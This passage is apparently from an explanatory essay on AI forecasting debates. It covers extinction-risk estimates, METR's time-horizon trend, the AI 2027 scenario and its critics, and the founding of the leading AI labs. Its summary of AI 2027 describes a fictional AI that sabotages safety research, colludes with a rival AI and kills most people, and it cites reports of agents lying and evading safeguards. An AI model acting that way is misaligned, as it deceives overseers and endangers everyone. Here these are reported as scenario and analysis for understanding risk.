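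A forecaster can instead use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Models that compare computers with the brain, such as Open Philanthropy's, rest on much less certain assumptions, and they estimate only when AI might arrive, not whether people would control it.

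Forecasters are then left with personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Participants had months to persuade each other. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, though normally useful for comparing forecasters, can't show who is better at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. The second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by about 0.0000003, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would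 take around a trillion forecasts to detect the difference with confidence.

That figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores on ordinary events would be identical, and the better forecaster would have a 95% chance of coming out ahead after about 80,000 questions. About 800 would be enough if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore difficult but possible to detect. However, a good record on 800 questions about rare events such as freak storms and bank failures would not show that someone could forecast human extinction.

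Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A high "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, can also show commitment to the cause. They recommend Ahmed's study to readers who want to understand why forecasting became so important in this community, when other scientists rely on peer review.

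They also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules encourage an uncertain forecaster to choose the high end of a range, because some rules give an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That average is the probability those beliefs imply, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

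Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of false precision is a remark by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They concluded that experts express vague fears as numbers, which officials then translate back into vague fears.

### Replies from Metaculus and from readers

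Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Nuclear escalation has hardly any precedents either, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to judge how likely it is. She also thought it useful to see estimates change. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion, while published articles were still contradicting each other.

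Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics, so the Ukraine example doesn't rebut their argument. The nuclear example is better because, in that case, a government can't wait for a good reference class.

Hickman also gives an example of how numbers clarify a disagreement, but it contains an error. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. After such an attack, this person raises the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. The mistake still supports her general point, because nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

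Narayanan and Kapoor end by claiming that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate this risk, nobody can know that restrictions would increase it. The objection is fair, because the claim is itself a forecast about an event with no precedent. Their argument would be stronger if they dropped the claim and said only that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. But the argument would then depend on how one weighs liberty against safety, which people could disagree about even if they agreed about all the evidence.

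Other academics share some of their doubts. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the assumptions behind existential risk from AI and recommended paying less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how societies use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of test results or economic effects can be useful if the question is about something that matters. They agreed with Metaculus users' 2024 forecast of a 96% chance that machines would match people by 2040, but only because the question defined a match as doing well in graduate exams.

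### Cotra on science and speculation

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model is an example of the speculative work under attack, answered two years later, after moving to METR. In *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026), she disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears do.

Cotra compares science to a court. A jury may not hear rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour is some evidence. Scientists similarly exclude arguments that a perfectly rational person would give some weight, and they require things like peer review and repeatable experiments. This makes science slow, but it lets people who start with very different opinions eventually agree. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, 94 years before the first report of the United Nations'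 climate panel. Cotra expects that if governments relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI sensibly.

But she also thinks that in the case of AI these standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial and found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to test the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. They didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

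The METR example is good evidence that research can fall behind, though it concerns productivity rather than catastrophe. Arrhenius is a weaker example, because Cotra could choose him knowing that he turned out to be right. In 1896 nobody could easily have distinguished his speculation from others that would fail. Cotra doesn't offer a rule that would let governments act on speculation about AI but not on speculation about vaccines.

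Cotra's solution is to produce evidence faster. Researchers once argued about whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them work without supervision, and people now do both. Researchers have also seen thousands of public cases of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. Cotra thinks scientists could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, even if the evidence never becomes as strong as it is for smoking and lung cancer. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better measurements and governments that respond to them, so the two sides would support much of the same research. They disagree about what to do if the danger might arrive before the evidence.

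### Criticism from inside

The former Manifold forecaster thinks the community overrates forecasting because its members enjoy it. In the post calling for an end to its funding, he compares forecasting to board games, but says that people who play board games don't claim to be improving the world. He argues that moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like progress even if no decision depends on it. He thinks that after so much spending, forecasters should have results comparable to those of charities that have freed hens from cages and saved lives from malaria. In the discussion of *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting*, another critic had found the public benefits of Metaculus and a similar platform underwhelming for their cost.

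The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that his group had advised AI companies and American national security officials but couldn't publish most of the details. He did say that the 2022 tournament had partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better tests of AI. Coefficient Giving also funded the institute, however, so this example does little to show that forecasts are useful to anyone outside the community. He acknowledged that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and he thought the institute's research would be much more helpful if it identified which experts to trust, which it was still working on.

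Insiders also worry about deference, the habit of adopting a respected person's view without working through the reasons. Suppose nine people would each have said 2050 for AGI, but each moves halfway towards a famous forecaster who says 2030. The group's median is now 2040, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A newcomer then makes the mistake worse by treating the ten similar answers as ten separate pieces of evidence. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* tried to avoid deference by asking the experts to answer from their own understanding.

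Valentine (2025), a rationalist who joined the community in 2011, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if the world still felt much the same by January 2028, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. He expected that people would otherwise push their timelines back a little and keep saying that AGI was just around the corner. He compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far.

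Valentine suspected that some people's fear of AI partly expressed old emotional pain, which agreement about the danger could not relieve. He admitted that he might be wrong and that the theory would be hard to disprove. His practical complaint, which doesn't depend on the theory, was that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He thought this had exhausted them, encouraged some to think that the end justified the means, and may have sped up AI development. He wanted people to describe a future they would like as well as one they feared.

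The first reply to his post objected that 2028 was a bad date for a test. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they already expected an uneventful 2028. This is a good objection to judging the forecasts by 2028, but it doesn't address Valentine's main question, which was how the community would notice if its alarm came from something other than evidence. Valentine also never defined "basically like it does today". AI has become far more capable since he wrote in 2025, but he could still say in 2028 that the warnings had grown and the catastrophe hadn't come.

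## Trend lines and scenarios, 2021 to August 2026

Critics had complained that nobody could check AI forecasts early enough for the check to be useful. Forecasters partly addressed this by writing detailed scenarios of the next few years, which readers could compare with events as they happened, and by measuring what AI systems could already do and extending the trend. Both methods gradually replaced comparisons with the brain.

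### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the best-known early story while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes an imaginary 2022, then a 2023 that builds on it, and so on through 2026. He thought most stories about the future were unrealistic because their authors chose the ending first. Writing year by year forced him to invent many details, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and wrote that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

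In the story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic, and excitement about them reaches absurd levels in 2023. By 2024 companies have stopped building much bigger models, and the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over chips. In 2025 AI plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy* as well as human experts, and developers improve their systems mainly by letting them run longer before answering. AI assistants finally do serious paid work in 2026, but world economic growth hasn't changed. By then, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into four territories with different official opinions. Kokotajlo based the falling cost of training on Cotra's biological anchors report, but assumed it would fall about 50% faster than she expected.

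ChatGPT came out 15 months later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. American export controls and expert-level AI play in *Diplomacy* came in late 2022, two or three years earlier than in the story, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda didn't happen. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of these events, so it is hard to say how much of the story's success was luck.

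Kokotajlo had planned to continue the story until it reached utopia, extinction or some equally final outcome. He and four co-authors published that part in 2025 as *AI 2027*. By then forecasters also had a new trend to extrapolate.

### METR's time horizon

In March 2025 the testing organisation METR proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked in four steps:

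1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
2. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length.
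3. They had each AI model try each task about eight times.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, h was 110 minutes.

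A model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above its 50% horizon. METR found that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than that horizon. o3's 50% horizon was 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, β is about 0.86, and the formula gives o3 a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

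GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, and every 143 days among models released from 2024 onwards. Kwa and colleagues trusted the faster trend less because it was based on only seven leading models.

They extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. The date depends heavily on which doubling time one uses:

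1. A horizon of 167 hours is about 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings.
2. At 207 days each, 6.5 doublings take 3.7 years. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, AI reaches the one-month horizon in December 2028.
3. At 143 days each, they take two and a half years, and AI gets there in November 2027.

METR's central date on the slower, long-run trend was mid-2029, a little later than this calculation gives, because o3 was already ahead of that trend.

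In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord welcomed METR's way of putting very different tasks on a common scale, and thought such a clear trend suggested that METR was measuring something real. But he pointed out that the time a task takes humans is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. AI struggles with simple spatial reasoning that takes people moments, and quickly does some things that would take them an extremely long time.

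The measure also depends on whose completion times are used. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Using the staff's times would shorten a model's horizon by the same factor, or two to four doublings, which would delay the one-month date by roughly 16 to 28 months on the slower trend. AI also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though it was improving on them at a similar rate.

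The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) later found that doublings of the time horizon aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon was passing through the 2-to-30-minute range would have seemed to improve faster than it did. This weakens the case for treating a few quick doublings as a permanent change of pace.

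### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025, two weeks after METR's result. Larsen had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and Dean was a student at Harvard. Lifland describes the writing process in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose idea it was. Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

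Kokotajlo and colleagues used the method of the 2021 story, writing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and got comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field. In early 2026 the company's AI speeds up its research on better algorithms by 50%. A year later AI does nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It has also developed goals of its own, and staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down,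 with China only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI designs its successors to share its goals, and people put it in charge of more and more because any country that refuses would fall behind. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that secretly serves both AIs. Robots build more robots until the AI no longer needs people, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, which happens to work.

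Lifland and his co-authors thought the race ending was more likely. He told AXRP that they wrote the other ending to show what success might involve, and because a single ending could have made them seem too confident. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't find a believable way for governments to allow it, so even their hopeful ending depends on luck.

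No story this detailed is likely to come true as written. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI developing the particular goals it has in the story. A story that chose the most likely event at every step would also have been unrealistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%, yet a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it.

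When the group started work in 2024, the year in the title, 2027, was about Kokotajlo's median. By publication he and his co-authors had later medians, but they kept the date because they still thought 2027 was among the most likely years and because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

### The critique of the timeline model

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks of its release. The scenario came with several technical supplements, and in June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the one on timelines and its code. titotal's main objection, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), was to the shape of one curve.

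The supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do all the coding that a company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extended METR's trend using the horizon for 80% success, which began at 15 minutes and at first doubled every four and a half months. The forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, then each chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years.

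They gave roughly 40% probability to an ordinary exponential curve and about the same to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

However large n becomes, the answer never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity in under four years. From a start of 15 minutes, the two curves give these waits:

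| Horizon needed | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

With the superexponential curve, the forecast depends little on how good AI is now or how good it has to become. A Reddit user changed the starting time horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is about 36 doublings shorter. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though its median moved to 2035.

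The 10% figure strongly affected the result, but the original model treated it as certain. The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research and applied this to both curves, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. Removing this assumption from the supplement's second, more complicated method delayed Lifland's median by about four years. A graph that the authors had shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model.

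To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. He concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model and should instead prefer plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland thanked titotal within hours and said the criticisms wouldn't move the group's overall median significantly, but he later added a note that they might. The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, appeared months later. The group acknowledged a bug in the code that handled research speed-ups and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029,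 using the simpler method and Lifland's inputs, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

But they defended the curve, and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argued that someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills for a two-thousand-year one. titotal had doubted this for projects of more ordinary length. He thought that an amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The argument about infinity is sound, but it doesn't show whether growth becomes faster than exponential at a horizon of an hour or a century,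 and the forecast depends on that.

The authors also rejected his advice about decisions. They wrote that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and that refusing to give a number usually means assuming AGI is far away. They saw "vibes" as the alternative to modelling, and thought vibes with a model were better than vibes alone. In a reply titled *The practical value of flawed models*, someone who works on AI governance doubted that there are good policies robust to extreme uncertainty.

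The authors are right that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. But their model's median moved by more than two years when someone checked the code, so the model gave little support to 2027 in particular. The year didn't come from the model, either. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline forecasts came late in the project and mainly explained the group's reasoning. Readers who saw a dated story next to pages of graphs could easily have assumed that the date came from the model.

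### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of extinction probabilities, published the best-known alternative to *AI 2027* in the same month. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to change society a great deal, but over decades.

They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. In diffusion, people slowly adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and people might come to expect software made for them personally only much later.

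Each stage has its own speed limit. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, institutions and regulators slow adoption for decades after the technology exists. A benchmark measures progress in methods, so a model can do very well on the bar exam without being much use to a law firm. On this view, METR's trend could continue for years and still be a poor guide to when AI will transform the economy.

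One objection is that people are already adopting AI quickly. A commenter on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that stories of companies struggling to use the technology matter little compared with its "insane revenue trend". Anthropic's coding tool, for example, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. That revenue is good evidence that AI is spreading quickly in software, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or courts, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays.

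A more serious problem is that an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, which can use their own inventions the same day, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't learn in a laboratory to do everything people do, because it would need real-world experience, which takes time to collect. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) raised a different doubt, that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet.

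In July 2025 members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for something they strongly disagreed about in the near term, and failed. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped them write a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They agreed that:

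- AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.
- AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail unpredictably at booking a flight in 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and AI should not control critical systems.
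- Companies should be open about their safety measures, and an intelligence explosion in secret would be dangerous.

They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, only just agreed that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029, because their medians for it were by then 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

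The two sides still disagree about what happens later. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, and that progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both sides could accept the same predictions for the next few years because those predictions don't test their competing theories. They said they were working on measurements that would test them.

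### Three revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced its criticised model in December 2025. Moravec and Cotra had used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why the group no longer did so. The group thought those forecasts had done surprisingly well, but that by 2025 the trend in METR's results was better evidence.

The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in chips and investment, AI speeding up research, and each doubling being easier than the last. It then estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. In the model's last stage, AI does all the research, and progress keeps accelerating if AI's research taste improves faster than new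 ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows down.

The new model predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one had. Most of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, and relatively little from new evidence. Lifland added more than a year to the model's date to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo still felt intuitively that automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

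| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two main reasons. First, METR had improved its test and measured several new models, and the forecasters now thought the horizon was doubling every four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland), instead of every five and a half. Second, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months on an exponential curve. The group also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting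 even earlier dates.

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about the superexponential curve, which could greatly change the answer. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

The group therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, its favourite, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that this excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated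 coder would arrive in May 2028.

The weak point is Kokotajlo's starting estimate of a 100% speed-up from AI. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as fast. METR's disrupted experiment with tools from late 2025 found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 20% instead would move the date to May 2029.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But each method only sets the amount of computation that an automated coder needs. The rest of each forecast comes from the same model, so their agreement can't rule out a mistake in that model.

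### Why people disagreed about the moving dates

Some people saw the December revision as the first of the repeated small delays that Valentine had predicted. titotal would see the size of the revisions as confirmation that the models could never support precise dates. He had warned that *AI 2027* covered a narrow range of possibilities and underestimated the uncertainty.

The authors thought that a forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring evidence. They subtitled the April revision "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for titotal's corrections but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

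The direction of the changes helps distinguish updating from making excuses. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, so a long series of delays would suggest bias. The project's dates moved later once and then earlier twice, which doesn't fit Valentine's pattern, though three revisions are too few to prove much. In 2025 Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's. By August 2026 his median for the similar automated coder was also 2030.

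In April the group changed its forecast partly because of new measurements. In December it was mostly correcting its own assumptions, with little new evidence about AI. Correcting them was honest, but it supports the critics' view that the earlier date had depended on choices nobody had tested. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations test influential models before people rely on them, as they do with climate and economic models.

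They also advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as armies prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. *AI 2027* uses the same comparison. It is a good reason to write the scenario but a weaker reason to put a year in the title, because most readers will remember the year but not how uncertain it was. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of the automated coder still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

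## The racing and cautionary camps, 2010 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors warned against a race between AI companies. People from their own community had founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies in that race. Many of the founders expected powerful AI within their lifetimes and decided to build it, although they thought it could be extremely dangerous.

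### The founding of three laboratories

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute gave him a $10,000 prize for it. He met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London. In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference in San Francisco, where Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel invested in DeepMind, the company Legg and Hassabis founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested. He had started to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays.

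Timelines Wiki names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the early AI safety organisations, so the same two men paid for warnings about superhuman AI and for one of the first companies that tried to build AGI. Legg also combined the two positions. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and called AI the greatest risk of the century.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, didn't trust Google with the technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others.

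Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its influence on OpenAI's decisions about safety. It disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI employees who advised him, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested.

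### The case for building it first

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives a full version of the argument for founding such a company:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so a careful company can't prevent it by staying out.
2. The danger depends on how the builders train, test and guard their systems.
3. A careful company can develop better safety practices, and its rivals will copy them because they compete for the same staff and customers.
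4. The total risk is therefore lower if the careful company takes part.

Amodei calls the third step a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is some public evidence that other companies copy Anthropic. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how capable its models were, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit that November, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only pressure.

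The obvious objection is that another competitor makes everyone hurry. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" here, because a company in the lead has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching powerful AI first, in which case the risk is 10%. If a rival gets there first, the extra competition raises the risk to 25%. The total is then ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 25% = 20%, the same as if the company had stayed out. If the competition raised the rivals' risk only to 22%, joining would cut the total to 18%, but if it raised their risk to 30%, the total would go up to about 23%.

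The history gives the objection some support. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by helping DeepMind get funding and by being "critical in the decision to start openai". He was teasing a critic, but the claim about DeepMind fits what happened in 2010. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up AI development, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Timelines Wiki calls this release the likely trigger for the "arms race" of 2023. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling a model that beat GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that having a company focused on safety was great, but was also "proliferation".

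Defenders reply that powerful AI would have come without any of them. Google researchers outside Yudkowsky's circle invented the transformer. This is a good reason to think somebody would have built systems like today's, but not that they would have done so by 2023.

Another weakness of the argument is that anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can use it. Musk and Altman used it against Google, and Amodei's group then left OpenAI to start another company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, such as one with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to compete.

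### Accelerationists and the OpenAI board

In 2022 a few anonymous Twitter users started a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. The best known called himself Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. He saw life and markets as earlier examples and AI as the next, and thought people should help it along. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought related ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

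Verdon's argument is weak, because a tendency in nature may be bad for people. Andreessen's deserves more attention, and some people in the other camp accept its premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose AI would prevent a million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to a million more deaths, but it would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than one in 8,000. The two camps therefore disagree less about the value of cures than about whether AI could kill everyone and whether a delay would make that less likely.

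In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors responsible, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

Accelerationists saw the affair as an attempt by effective altruists to wreck a successful company out of fear, but the evidence for that is thin. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events found that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from directors, and that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

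The crisis is better evidence about who controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that profit wouldn't decide how they used AGI, but the board couldn't hold out against staff and investors. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. According to Timelines Wiki, some people considered the outcome a failure for AI safety, because Altman wanted to move fast.

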